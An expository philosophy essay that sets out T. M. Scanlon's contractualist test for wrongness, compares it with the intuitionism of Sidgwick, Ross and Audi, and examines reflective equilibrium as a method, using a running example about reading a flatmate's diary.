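# Scanlon's method of judging moral principles by reasons, compared with intuitionism

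## Reasons, principles and intuitions in moral argument

Contractualism is a theory of right and wrong that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon has defended since the early 1980s, most fully in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. He judges a moral principle by the reasons people have for and against living under it, and he holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Intuitionism is an older family of views on which people can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. Both contractualists and intuitionists want to explain how a person who is unsure what is right could reach a justified answer, but they disagree about where the explanation should start.

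Suppose Anna finds her flatmate Ben's diary on the kitchen table, reads twenty pages out of curiosity and puts it back. Ben never finds out. Anna's friend Tom sees nothing wrong with this, since Ben has lost nothing. Another friend, Maya, thinks Anna acted wrongly, and she could answer Tom in two quite different ways.

She could say that reading someone's diary without permission is plainly wrong, and that Tom will see this too if he thinks about it calmly. Or she could ask him to imagine everyone living under a principle that lets people read each other's private papers whenever they are curious and can do it unnoticed, and then go through the reasons for and against it. People who keep diaries want to choose who knows what is in them. They also want to leave a diary in the kitchen and go to work without worrying, which they couldn't do under this principle, even in weeks when nobody read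 a page. The only reason for the principle is the pleasure of satisfying one's curiosity.

Maya's argument from reasons has the same structure as Scanlon's argument for privacy in general in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a draft paper of October 2025. He argues that people have reason to want others to keep out of their private lives, and to want justified confidence that others will do so. He adds that people need conventions to settle what counts as private, since a community could draw the line in several places. Once a needed and fair convention exists, breaking it is wrong even if doing so has no other bad effect. Maya could use this point to answer Tom's remark that Ben has lost nothing.

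Even when Maya says "plainly wrong", she can give the diary's privacy as a reason. But she doesn't explain why that privacy should matter so much to Tom. When she argues from the principle, she does give an explanation, but it depends on the judgment that the diary-keeper's reasons are good enough to rule the principle out, given the reader's curiosity. Tom could ask how she knows that. The hardest question between the two approaches is probably whether she can answer him without relying on another intuition.

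### What the terms mean

A *reason* is a consideration that counts for or against an action or attitude. The heat of a stove is a reason not to touch it. Scanlon came to think that reasons never depend on desires. In *The path to What We Owe to Each Other* (2020), a conversation with Foisneau, he recalls avoiding the issue for about ten years. Then, one Monday in the summer of 1993 or 1994, he sat down to write a "confession" to himself about what he believed, and by Tuesday he had convinced himself. A thirsty person who wants water sees the fact that water would relieve the thirst as a reason to drink. The wanting adds nothing to that reason. People also want things they have no reason to want. So an objection to a moral principle is more than a report of what somebody dislikes, and other people can assess it.

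A reason is *sufficient* when it is good enough to justify a choice, given the opposing reasons. There can be sufficient reasons on both sides, as when someone could take a job abroad or stay at home and neither choice would be a mistake. Scanlon treats sufficiency as more basic than a reason's weight, which raises the question of how people compare reasons.

Scanlon uses *principle* to mean a general claim that certain considerations are, or are not, sufficient reason to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. He likens it to what Kant called the universalisation of a maxim. Most principles leave room for exceptions, so "Never read a diary" is too crude to be a good example. Many are only what Scanlon calls schemas, which specify the kind of consideration that could justify an exception but not how serious it would have to be. People have to use judgment to decide that.

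An *intuition* is a judgment, or an impression that something is true, that a person has not inferred from other judgments. Maya's first reaction to hearing what Anna did is an intuition, even if she later finds arguments to support it. A *considered judgment* is one that seems true on reflection, under good conditions for judging, such as when the person is calm and knows the facts. Many intuitions do not survive such reflection, and some considered judgments result from long argument, so the two terms overlap but differ in meaning. Scanlon warns in the draft that considered judgments are the inquirer's own, not a survey of common opinion. They also remain open to revision, however clear they once seemed. The search for *reflective equilibrium* is the process of revising judgments and principles against each other until they fit.

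### Three uses of the word "intuitionism"

Philosophers have used the name "intuitionism" for a view about moral knowledge, a view about how many basic principles there are, and a way of working with examples. A person can accept any of these without the others, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

Intuitionism about moral knowledge is the view that people can know some moral truths directly. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick distinguished three kinds by what people are supposed to know in this way. A perceptional intuitionist thinks that conscience judges particular acts one by one, so that Maya simply sees that what Anna did that afternoon was wrong. A dogmatic intuitionist thinks that people grasp general rules, such as the rules against lying and breaking promises. Sidgwick found those rules too vague and too likely to conflict to be the foundation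 of ethics. He was a philosophical intuitionist, who looked for a few deeper principles that could explain and correct the rules. He required that the principles have clear terms, that they remain self-evident under careful reflection, that they be consistent with each other, and that competent judges agree on them. One principle he accepted was that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. On this basis he defended utilitarianism, the view that acts are right when they produce the most happiness overall. Intuitionism about moral knowledge is therefore compatible with different views of what morality requires.

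G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), confined intuitions to judgments about what is good in itself. He thought that whether an act is right depends on its effects, which nobody can know by intuition. H. A. Prichard, by contrast, denied in his 1912 article "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" that people need an argument to get from the facts of a situation to a conclusion about what someone in it ought to do. He thought that this step is immediate. W. D. Ross took a more guarded position in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that *prima facie duties* are self-evident. These are features of an act, such as keeping a promise, each of which makes the act a duty unless another morally significant feature overrides it. On his view, a conclusion about a person's actual duty, which depends on every feature of the case, is never self-evident.

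Robert Audi, the best-known defender of Ross's approach today, has loosened the idea of self-evidence further. In *The Good in the Right* (2004), he counts a proposition as self-evident if an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it. Such a proposition may be far from obvious. It can take a long time to understand, thoughtful people may disagree about it for a while, and there may also be arguments for it. This answers the caricature of intuitionists as people who announce moral truths and refuse to discuss them. It also brings intuitionism closer in practice to Scanlon's method. Scanlon thanks Audi for comments on the 2025 draft.

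John Rawls used "intuitionist" in a different sense. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), an intuitionist believes that there are several first principles, that they can conflict, and that no rule gives any of them priority, so people have to balance them by what seems most nearly right. The principles need not be self-evident. Ross was an intuitionist both in this sense and in the sense concerned with moral knowledge. Sidgwick fits Rawls's description badly because he wanted a principle that would settle conflicts among the rules of common sense. Scanlon has a single formula, but it relies on a variety of reasons with no rule for ranking them, so an opponent could say that he fits the description rather well.

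Finally, critics often call it intuitionism when philosophers build principles from verdicts on cases, as Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm have done. They change one detail of an example at a time, note where the verdict shifts, and look for a principle that fits the verdicts. Scanlon does this too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he used one of Thomson's trolley cases in his 2008 book to argue against a principle about intentions. Someone who works from cases also need not think that the verdicts are self-evident, and may treat them as evidence that a better theory could overturn. The use of examples therefore does not separate Scanlon from intuitionists, who disagree with him about moral knowledge and what explains it.

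### Scanlon's formula

Scanlon gives the standard statement of contractualism on page 153 of his 1998 book. An act is wrong, he writes, if doing it in the circumstances would be "disallowed by any set of principles for the general regulation ..." that meets a certain condition. The condition is that nobody could reasonably reject the set as the basis of an agreement among everyone, made with knowledge of the facts and without coercion.

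Joshua Cohen (2015), in *The original position and Scanlon's contractualism*, traces the theory back to Scanlon's 1982 paper and replaces Scanlon's "if" with "just in case". On this stronger reading, an act is wrong if and only if it fails the test. Scanlon needs this reading if he wants to explain what wrongness consists in, rather than give one mark of it among others.

In Scanlon's formula, "any" means "every", so an act is wrong if every unrejectable set of principles, meaning every set that no one could reasonably reject, disallows it. Elsewhere, including in the interview with Foisneau, Scanlon says instead that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The two versions agree as long as each set of principles either permits or disallows the act. If every unrejectable set disallows the act, then every set that permits it can be reasonably rejected.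 Conversely, if every set that permits the act can be reasonably rejected, then every unrejectable set must disallow it.

Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains why Scanlon does not simply ask which principles people accept. Some people are so modest that they think their own interests matter less than everyone else's, and they put up with bad treatment without complaint. If actual acceptance were the standard, it would be right to treat them badly. But they could reasonably reject a principle that permitted such treatment, whether or not they ever do. Politika's *Rightness as Justifiability*, an introduction to the theory, gives a related explanation for the double negative in "could not reasonably reject". It might not be unreasonable for a generous person to accept a principle that demanded a great sacrifice of her, but it would still be wrong for others to take advantage of her generosity.

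For Scanlon, it is reasonable to do what one has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. Someone who refuses to believe what the evidence clearly supports is unreasonable in this sense, but calling them unreasonable is not a moral criticism. In the moral case, he specifies the range by describing the people who might reject a principle. They want principles that "others, similarly motivated, could not reasonably reject", as Reynolds quotes from the book in an interview with Scanlon for the *Brown Political Review*. Anyone with that aim has to consider the burdens other people would bear without a given principle. Justification is therefore what Scanlon calls interactive, because nobody can settle whether one person's objection is good enough without considering everyone else's reasons.

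### The steps of the test

Scanlon does not offer a mechanical procedure. The reasoning can still be set out in order, and Anna's case will do to illustrate it.

1. Formulate a principle that would permit the act. Anna's might be that curiosity is sufficient reason to read another person's private papers when nobody is likely to notice.
2. Identify the positions that people would occupy if everyone accepted the principle. There are readers and diary-keepers, and also the friends and relatives whom diary-keepers write about. One person can occupy more than one position, as Anna does if she keeps a diary herself.
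3. List the reasons that people in each position have for wanting the principle or for objecting to it. These have to be *personal reasons*, which someone has because of how living under the principle would affect his or her own life. They also have to be *generic reasons*, which anyone in that position would typically have, whatever his or her particular tastes.
4. Compare the objections with the reasons that others have for wanting the principle. Diary-keepers stand to lose control over what others know about them, along with the confidence that they have it. If they get their way, readers will have to do without some entertainment.
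5. Draw the verdict. If someone's objection is a sufficient reason for rejecting the principle, given everyone else's reasons, the principle fails. The act is wrong if every other principle that would permit it fails too.

The last clause is easy to overlook. A principle allowing people to open a diary when they have good evidence that its author is in danger might well pass the test. That principle would not apply to Anna, who had no such evidence, but it shows that an act can be permissible even if one principle allowing it fails the test.

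The comparison in the fourth step is sometimes very simple. In Politika's example, Peter and James have both been injured in an accident, Peter more seriously. Each has a reason to want treatment first. Peter can reasonably reject a principle that lets the rescuers begin with James, but James cannot reasonably reject one that gives priority to the more urgent case. In the 1998 book, Scanlon compared objections only in pairs like this, one person's against another's. He has since given up that restriction, mainly because of cases in which rescuers can save either a few people or many.

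Scanlon also has a reason for asking about a whole life under a principle rather than a single act. Suikkanen imagines a kind of treatment that mildly amuses the person who does it and does the victim only trivial harm, but seriously harms anyone who suffers it repeatedly. No single act of this kind seems worth complaining about, but a principle permitting them all would make some people's lives much worse, and they could object on that ground. The diary case also shows that a principle can itself cause a loss of confidence, even if no one ever acts on it.

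### Which reasons count

Personal reasons include much besides pleasure and pain. Suikkanen lists bodily harm, being unable to rely on other people's assurances and having no control over what happens to one's own body, and notes that Scanlon rejects the idea that well-being is a single measure of all these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that distributes benefits and burdens by race with one that distributes the same benefits and burdens at random. Someone who does badly under the racist principle may be no worse off materially than someone who does badly under the random one, but she has an additional objection, because the racist principle denies her standing as an equal. The example is persuasive, though a sceptic may suspect that "standing" is already a moral idea.

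Other considerations, such as the wrongness of the act itself, do not count as grounds for rejecting a principle. Ben cannot reject Anna's principle on the ground that reading his diary would wrong him, since that is what he and Anna are trying to find out. Suikkanen calls this the deontic restriction ("deontic" means "concerning duty and permission"). The restriction still allows people to appeal to what they are entitled to under *other* principles that are not currently in dispute. Someone assessing a duty to help the needy, for example, can take existing rules of property for granted. Those rules must be tested in turn, with something else held fixed.

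No one can object on behalf of a group either. Ben may not add his flatmates' annoyance to his own and present the total as a single large complaint, because no one bears that total. Scanlon told Foisneau that he restricts objections in this way because the wrongness he has in mind concerns the complaint an individual would have against being treated in a certain way. He also wanted to keep a great many small inconveniences from outweighing one person's agony.

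Scanlon also denies that impersonal values by themselves give anyone a ground for rejecting a principle about how people may treat each other. A historian, for example, might think that the world is richer when people read old diaries, apart from any benefit to the readers. Scanlon does not deny that such values exist, and someone may have a personal reason to want the freedom to pursue them.

Because the reasons must be generic, Ben cannot strengthen his objection by being exceptionally secretive, and Anna cannot dismiss it by discovering that he is exceptionally open. *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) raises a real difficulty with this requirement. Generic reasons are present in only some of the cases a principle covers, so the principle seems to apply even where its justification does not. Suppose Ben does not care who reads his diary but has never said so. The usual reason for forbidding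 Anna to read it is missing, but the principle still forbids her. Scanlon can reply that people need rules they can follow without detailed knowledge of each other's minds, and that Ben was always free to give permission. This seems to me a decent reason for having the principle, but it is less clear that it explains why Anna wrongs Ben in particular.

### The questions of content and acceptance

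Scanlon wants his formula to answer two questions together. The *question of content* is what it is for an act to be right or wrong. The *question of acceptance* is why we should treat moral standards as normally overriding. He means the second question to cover what people may demand of others as well as what they must do themselves, so he finds the traditional question "Why be moral?" misleading.

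Scanlon argues in the 2025 draft that a complete and consistent list of wrong acts would not be enough, because it might be only a tidy version of the prohibitions that a society has drummed into its members. He finds the same worry in Elizabeth Anscombe and Jeremy Bentham, who agree about little else. Anscombe thought that the idea of a moral law becomes empty once people stop believing in a divine lawgiver. Bentham claimed that words like "ought" and "wrong" have a meaning only when utilitarians explain them. Scanlon reads both as asking what gives morality its authority.

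In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) uses Plato's *Gorgias* to show that answers to the question of why we should be moral tend to fail in one of two ways. It is circular to tell people that they should be moral because it would be wrong not to be. Telling them that honesty will make them rich changes the subject, because it offers them something like a bribe. Socrates tries to avoid both faults by arguing that injustice disorders the soul and that the health of the soul matters more than anything else. Scanlon does not find this very convincing, but he thinks it is the right kind of answer. His own answer is that people have good reason to want to live with others on terms they can justify to them. If Ben complains about a principle, the others can tell him that they took his reasons as seriously as anyone else's.

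An intuitionist may decline to answer the question of acceptance. According to Scanlon, Prichard never raised it because he used "ought" in a single sense and so thought there was nothing left to ask once a person knows her duty. Other intuitionists could say that the wrongness of an act is a sufficient reason not to do it and needs no further explanation. Scanlon does not rule this out. This answer would cause little difficulty between Maya and Tom, since both care about acting rightly. It would be less helpful to someone who agrees that people call it wrong to read diaries but wants to know why that should stop her.

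Scanlon's answer has problems too. Nicholas Southwood, another contractualist, thinks it does not go deep enough. Scanlon replies that he cannot see how to go deeper, because claims about reasons are the bedrock, or perhaps "the shifting sand". He described a further worry to Foisneau. People plausibly care whether they can justify their actions to others in some general sense, but a further step is needed to show that they should care about the special kind of justification in his formula, which restricts the reasons that count. Scanlon admits that he moved too easily from one to the other. An intuitionist could accept the general idea and hold that an act is justifiable to others simply because it is right.

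### Scanlon's works on the subject

Scanlon wrote "Contractualism and Utilitarianism" in 1980, as he told Reynolds, and published it in 1982. In it he gave an account of morality as a whole and located its "motivational basis" in a desire to be able to justify oneself to others. Hieronymi, in *Of Metaethics and Motivation*, recalls that Scanlon thought at the time that philosophers had underrated contractualism on this point especially. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he replaced the desire with reasons and narrowed the subject to what we owe to each other, which leaves out such faults as neglecting one's talents. In his 2003 essay "Rawls on Justification" he claimed that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method in ethics. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008) he argued that an agent's intentions have no direct bearing on whether an act is permissible. In *Being Realistic about Reasons*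 (2014), according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defended the view that some truths about reasons do not depend on us and cannot be reduced to non-normative truths. He set out difficulties in his own theory in "Contractualism and Justification", which appeared in Stepanians and Frauchiger's *Reason, Justification, and Contractualism* (2021). He reprinted the essay in *Morality and Responsibility*, where he describes the main difficulty as the amount of moral content that judgments about sufficient reasons already have. "Contractualism and Intuitionism" began as a lecture in Zurich in 2022, and he presented the draft at New York University's law school on 9 October 2025. In it he regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an agreement, whereas he thinks it rests on facts about reasons. The draft appears to be unpublished as of December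 2026.

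## Why Scanlon calls reflective equilibrium the only defensible method

In 2003, Scanlon called reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" and said that apparent alternatives to it are illusory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and Michael DePaul has called it "the only rational game in town" for moral theorists.

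A utilitarian, a Kantian or an intuitionist can search for reflective equilibrium, and contractualism is one of the views they might hold at the end. So Scanlon does not mean that everyone who thinks well about Anna and the diary will ask which principles people could reasonably reject. Someone could accept everything he holds about method and still reject his theory of right and wrong.

Scanlon made the claim in *Rawls on Justification*, which tries to sort out three ideas of justification in Rawls's work. The first is reflective equilibrium. The second is the derivation of principles from the original position, an imaginary situation in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The third, public reason, requires citizens to settle constitutional questions by appeal to political values that all of them have reason to care about. These ideas are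 in some tension. People who seek reflective equilibrium appear to work upwards, from the judgments they feel surest of to the principles that explain them. In the argument from the original position, Rawls works downwards, from principles to just institutions and from those to just shares. Scanlon's own theory also works in both directions, so he needs to explain how they fit together.

### The stages of the method

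A person seeking reflective equilibrium begins with her considered judgments. For Rawls, these are judgments she makes when she is able to judge correctly, wants to do so, and is in circumstances that allow it. They can be at any level of generality. Maya, for example, might be sure that Anna wronged Ben, that people should have some control over who knows about their private lives, and that a moral principle has to apply to everyone alike.

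She then looks for principles that would account for these judgments. Suppose she tries the principle that nobody may read another person's private papers without permission. It fits her judgment about Anna. But Maya also thinks that a historian may read the diary of a farmer who died in 1850 and never gave permission. She can limit the principle to the papers of living people, or she can decide that the historian is wrong to read the diary after all. No rule settles which she should do. She has to ask whether the principle or the judgment seems more credible now that she knows they conflict, and then check whether her answer conflicts with her other judgments and principles.

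If Maya only makes the opinions she started with consistent, she will reach what Rawls called *narrow* reflective equilibrium. To reach *wide* reflective equilibrium, she also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about matters like what a person is and how societies work. Tom might convince her that the dead have no interests, which would support limiting the principle to the living. Norman Daniels, a leading defender of the wide version, added an *independence constraint*, which requires a background theory to rest partly on judgments other than those that already support the principle. If Maya believed that the dead have no interests only because she was sure the historian was innocent, the theory would give her principle no extra support.

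Rawls's ideal of reflective equilibrium requires the inquirer to consider every principle she could plausibly adopt, together with all the relevant philosophical arguments. He doubted that anyone could ever finish, and in *A Theory of Justice* he compared his own principles with only a few familiar rivals. Carl Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks the ideal is still useful because philosophers who can't consider everything can limit their inquiry in the least harmful way, by addressing the most compelling opposing views rather than straw men.

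### Describing an outlook and deciding what to believe

Scanlon distinguishes between going through these stages to describe a moral outlook, one's own or somebody else's, and going through them to decide what to believe. An anthropologist could use the method to describe the morality of a community she finds repulsive. She would succeed if the principles she arrived at matched its members' judgments, even if she believed none of them.

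Rawls partly encouraged the descriptive reading. He compared the search for principles of justice to a linguist's attempt to state the grammar behind native speakers' sense of which sentences are correct, and in the 1970s he called the method "a kind of psychology". But he also let people change their judgments to fit an attractive principle, which makes little sense if the judgments are only data. Rawls himself noted that astronomers cannot change the motions of the planets to fit a more attractive theory.

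The two readings give different reasons for setting aside judgments that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain. If Maya wants to describe Tom's outlook, she should ignore what he says in a temper because he may not really think it, but if Tom is deliberating, he should ignore it because it is less likely to be true. Scanlon considers deliberation the more important use of the method. His claim that the method has no defensible alternative makes sense only for deliberation, because there are other ways to find out what somebody thinks, such as giving them a questionnaire.

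Rawls also wanted to discard judgments in which people have little confidence. This seems doubtful advice for someone deliberating. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines two principles, P and Q, that imply different verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone hesitantly agrees with all ten of P's verdicts. She is certain of one of Q's and has no confidence in the other nine. If only confident judgments count, Q has more support, although P fits most of what she is inclined to believe. Perhaps her one certainty should outweigh ten hesitant judgments, but she ought to decide that by reflection, not by a rule that excludes hesitant judgments from the start. According to Knight, Scanlon sees nothing wrong with trying to account for the hesitant judgments too, and thinks only that the confident ones may be a good place to start.

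### Why the alternatives seem to collapse

Scanlon's argument against the alternatives can be pieced together from his reply to critics who find reflective equilibrium empty. Joseph Raz complained that it is not really a method, because it only sends philosophers back to their usual arguments about the merits of different methods and theories. Peter Singer called the wide version "close to vacuous". Scanlon largely agrees with the description. In a 2003 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares the method to "a level playing field of intuitive justification", on which principles and judgments of every kind compete for people's allegiance. A critic who thinks she has found a better source of moral knowledge can therefore argue for it within the method.

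Suppose a critic of reflective equilibrium proposes a different method, which must give some considerations authority over others. She might trust only axioms, only verdicts on particular cases, or only desires that would survive full information, as Richard Brandt more or less did. People can ask her why they should trust those considerations. If she gives a reason, she relies on a judgment that seems true to her on reflection, and others can compare it with everything else that seems true to them, including the judgments she wants them to ignore. If she gives no reason, she has no defence against someone who trusts something else. In either case, she has not found a way to defend a moral view without reflective equilibrium.

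Reflective equilibrium can take in the evidence that supporters of every rival method bring, but it rules out their claim that this evidence has a special status before anyone has compared it with the rest. Scanlon names two views that are incompatible with the method. One is that we can single out a class of judgments in advance as justified on some other basis. The other is that we can leave some class of considered judgments out of the process altogether. Brandt's facts about informed desire may turn out to matter a great deal, but he cannot assume from the start that nothing else matters.

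Deduction from self-evident axioms is a good test of this argument because it looks so unlike mutual adjustment. Suppose a philosopher, Clara, hopes to deduce all of ethics from axioms, one of which is that lying is always wrong. She then thinks about a murderer who comes to the door and asks where her friend is hiding. Her axiom implies that she must not lie to him, but it seems plain to her that she may. She can qualify the axiom, or she can keep it because she is still surer of it than of her verdict about the murderer. Either way, she has compared the two and gone with the one that seemed more credible, as people do when they seek reflective equilibrium.

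Clara's method is different only if she gives the verdict no weight at all. She then has to explain why she should disregard something that seems so clearly true. She might reply that verdicts about vivid cases are products of evolution or emotion and tend to be unreliable. This could be a good reply, but it is a background theory, and she would have to show that it is more credible than the verdicts it discredits and that it does not also discredit her axioms. The same is true outside ethics. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a few axioms that he took to be laws of logic. When Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them, Frege took it as a reason to doubt the axioms rather than to accept the contradiction.

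Real intuitionists have rarely been as stubborn as Clara would have to be. Sidgwick's requirements for an axiom allow other considerations to count against a principle that seems self-evident. Scholars dispute whether he also treated common-sense morality as evidence. Singer has argued that Sidgwick compared his principles with common sense to win over its supporters, not because he thought the comparison gave him a reason to believe the principles.

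But Scanlon's argument probably establishes less than he suggests. Being justified in a belief is different from being able to show that one is. A ten-year-old who understands that it is bad to hurt a dog for no reason may be justified in believing it, though she has never compared it with a principle or a background theory. On Audi's account, adequately understanding a self-evident proposition is enough to justify believing it. Someone who follows Audi can agree that people have to use reflective equilibrium to answer a challenge or settle a doubt, but deny that all their justification comes from it. So Scanlon seems right about how to make up one's mind, but his argument does not settle whether some beliefs were justified before anyone reflected on them.

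### The two directions of argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warns readers to notice whether an argument leads towards first principles or starts from them, and compares the two to the outward and return halves of a racecourse. In "Contractualism and Justification", Scanlon recalls that he followed Aristotle's model. Liam Murphy quotes the passage in *Nonlegislative Justification* and explains that Scanlon first used reflective equilibrium to find the contractualist procedure, which he thought gave the best account of at least part of morality. Scanlon then used that procedure to reason "from first principles" about which acts are wrong and why.

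Maya could reason in the same way. She first considers several things that seem true to her: that Anna acted wrongly, that people who have been harmed may demand an explanation from whoever harmed them, and that moral requirements matter more than rules of etiquette. She asks what would make sense of them all, and arrives at the idea that people act wrongly when they cannot justify what they do to those it affects. She then applies this idea by comparing the diary-keeper's reasons with the reader's, and concludes that Anna's act was wrong *because* diary-keepers could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Her first judgment about Anna was part of her evidence for the idea, but she does not use that judgment as a premise when she applies it.

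This resembles how astronomers reason when they accept a theory of gravity because it fits observed orbits and then use the theory to explain those orbits. Scanlon holds that whether an argument is objectionably circular depends on its aim. An argument meant to show that a certain act is wrong fails if it already assumes an answer to whether the act is wrong. Maya would make this mistake if her verdict about the diary were her only ground for the contractualist test. She avoids it if the test also accounts for promises, physical harm and much else, and if the idea of living on justifiable terms with other people appeals to her in its own right. Daniels's independence constraint requires much the same thing.

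Murphy compares this order of argument with that of Thomson and Kamm, who treat some judgments about particular cases as fixed but want more than principles that fit them. Thomson thinks people know their moral beliefs are true only if they know what makes them true, and Kamm requires a correct principle to express some plausible value, or some plausible conception of persons or of relations between them. Philosophers who begin with cases might not find such an explanation. Scanlon begins with one, the justifiability of people's actions to those they affect, which Murphy calls a "master idea". In Stepanians and Frauchiger's volume, Rainer Forst considers this idea so important that he suggests Scanlon should replace reasons with justification as his basic concept.

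Murphy sees two advantages in Scanlon's procedure. If philosophers can derive duties from considerations that are not themselves about duties, they explain more than an orderly list of duties would. They also gain a way to think about exceptions that nobody has fully specified. Kamm's method calls for as many judgments about intricate cases as prove necessary, and Murphy suspects that many people reach a point where they have no judgment to offer. They could still compare the reasons of the people involved in a case. How easy this is depends on how clear those comparisons turn out to be.

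Reflective equilibrium may also lead a person to Scanlon's general idea but not to his formula. Murphy, for example, finds the idea of justifiability to others very attractive but thinks Scanlon goes wrong in testing principles for "the general regulation of behavior". Legislators can consider what would happen if everyone followed a rule, because enforcement ensures that most people will. In Murphy's view, a person deciding how to treat somebody has no right to assume any particular level of compliance, and should simply compare her reasons for acting with others' reasons to object. Scanlon expects such disagreements. In the 2025 draft he recommends stating the vague idea of justifiability in more specific ways, finding where each version goes wrong and looking for a better one. He includes his own formula among the versions with serious problems.

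### When the test conflicts with a judgment

Imagine that Maya applied the test carefully and it implied that Anna had done nothing wrong. Since no judgment or theory is immune to revision, she would have several ways to restore the balance. Scanlon lists these:

- She can change her mind about Anna. This makes sense if the contractualist account is plausible and enlightening in general, and if it also explains why morality should matter to her.
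- She can keep her judgment and revise the account. She may have been wrong about which kinds of reason people can use to reject a principle, or about whether a certain reason was sufficient.
- She can give up contractualism and adopt another account of right and wrong. She then has to ask what answer the new account supports to the question of acceptance.
- She can decide that the question of acceptance needs no answer, because the wrongness of an act is in itself a sufficient reason not to do it.
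- She can conclude, "more darkly", as Scanlon puts it, that morality cannot live up to its aspiration to be justifiable to everyone.

Scanlon rules out none of these at the start. He has mostly changed his mind by revising the account, as when he stopped comparing objections only in pairs. Murphy mentions another revision Scanlon is open to, which concerns cases like a vaccine that protects everyone from a serious disease but will kill one person in a million. Once the deaths have happened, each person who died has a very strong complaint, but beforehand everyone has good reason to want the vaccine. Johann Frick has argued that contractualists should assess people's complaints by their prospects beforehand. If that were the only way to avoid an unacceptable verdict about vaccines, Scanlon would have a reason to change the structure of his test.

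The kind of equilibrium Scanlon wants must also include the judgment that everyone has reason to be guided by moral standards, so Maya would not finish her search just by making her verdicts agree with each other. This requirement favours theories like his, since he designed contractualism to meet it. An intuitionist will ask why she should accept the requirement, and Scanlon's list allows her to reject it.

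### Kelly and McGrath's example

The best-known recent objection is that someone can follow the method perfectly from an unreasonable starting point and still reach an unreasonable view. In "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010), Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath consider someone whose considered judgments include "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly." Rawls's conditions don't exclude this judgment, since the person may be calm, well informed, disinterested and entirely confident. She could then bring all her beliefs into wide reflective equilibrium without making a mistake and still believe in the requirement to kill. Because her view would still be unreasonable, Kelly and McGrath conclude that the method cannot be correct as it stands. They contrast it with the scientific study of fruit flies, in which good procedure will normally filter out baseless initial opinions,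 and any that survived would no longer be unreasonable to hold.

Knight offers three replies. First, he thinks Kelly and McGrath neglect the process itself, since anyone who seriously considered rival principles, arguments and background theories would be extremely likely to lose her belief in random killing. Second, the method does not lead her to this belief, because she already had it. Third, he doubts that science would do any better with beliefs as bizarre as hers. His example is someone who believes that God created fruit flies within the past 10,000 years and that she has a religious duty to disregard all evidence to the contrary. Knight thinks she could devote herself to studying fruit flies and still hold unreasonable views about where they come from.

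The first reply has some force, but it is a prediction about psychology, and Kelly and McGrath only need the killer to be possible. Pointing out that she already had the belief helps very little, since they object that the method lets her keep it. The comparison with science is unfair in one respect, because a researcher who refuses to look at contrary evidence violates scientific procedure, whereas the killer breaks no rule of reflective equilibrium.

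Scanlon's position is stronger than this exchange suggests, because he never claimed that reaching equilibrium shows a person's beliefs to be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that one can accept that somebody is well informed and has searched conscientiously without accepting that she is justified in her conclusions. In *Being Realistic about Reasons*, he said more directly that the force of an equilibrium depends on the merits of the judgments a person makes in reaching it, beginning with her decision to count something as a considered judgment. The killer made her mistake at the outset, when she judged it reasonable to believe in random killing.

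This answers the objection, but only by relying on a judgment about reasons. We can't identify the killer's mistake by requiring that judgments be made calmly or confidently. Other people can identify it only because they judge, correctly, that there is no reason to kill people at random. Kelly and McGrath would take this to confirm that much of the interesting work lies in recognising reasonable starting points, not in pursuing equilibrium. Scanlon counts this recognition as part of the method. An intuitionist may reply that he has now included intuition in the method too, at least if judgments about what there is reason to do are intuitions.

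### Whether the method can be objective

Even sensible people who follow the method may reach different results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics including Ronald Dworkin and Sem de Maagt have pressed this point and asked how several conflicting views could each be objectively justified. The worry goes beyond ordinary moral disagreement. Reflective equilibrium allows that a person can be wrong about a particular belief, because it may clash with her other beliefs. But most people think she could be wrong about morality even if all her beliefs fitted together, and fit alone cannot rule that out.

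The defender of the method therefore seems to face a choice. If she relies on coherence, she has no ground for preferring one coherent outlook to another, and justification becomes relative to what each person believed at the start. If she admits only reasonable judgments to the process, she needs to know which ones are reasonable, and she appears to be an intuitionist. She can avoid the choice by letting the process itself settle which judgments are reasonable. Critics such as de Maagt object that the method then includes disputes about method without resolving them.

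Scanlon holds that when an inquirer's equilibrium conflicts with somebody else's, she should trace the difference to its source. They may have begun with different considered judgments, made different adjustments later or thought about different principles. At each point she can ask which of them decided better, and she may well find that the other person did. If she finds nothing to criticise on either side, she should conclude that both views are equally justified. Scanlon calls this pluralism, and it is itself a judgment about the merits of the two views, which anyone can dispute. He also maintained in 2003 that if the method led people to doubt that morality is objective, this would be no objection to the method, since they would have learned something about morality. This seems right, because it would be strange to choose a method of inquiry by whether it guaranteed a welcome answer.

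But de Maagt also thinks there is another method. The Stanford entry mentions his "transcendentalism" among the ways of justifying moral views without reflective equilibrium. In a *transcendental argument*, a philosopher starts from something nobody can deny about herself and works out what she must accept if it is true. The best known is Christine Korsgaard's. People who act have to treat some considerations as reasons, and Korsgaard argues that they can do this only if they value their own humanity, and that they must then value the humanity of others. If she is right, a person who denies that other people matter contradicts something she is committed to just by acting, even if her opinions fit together well.

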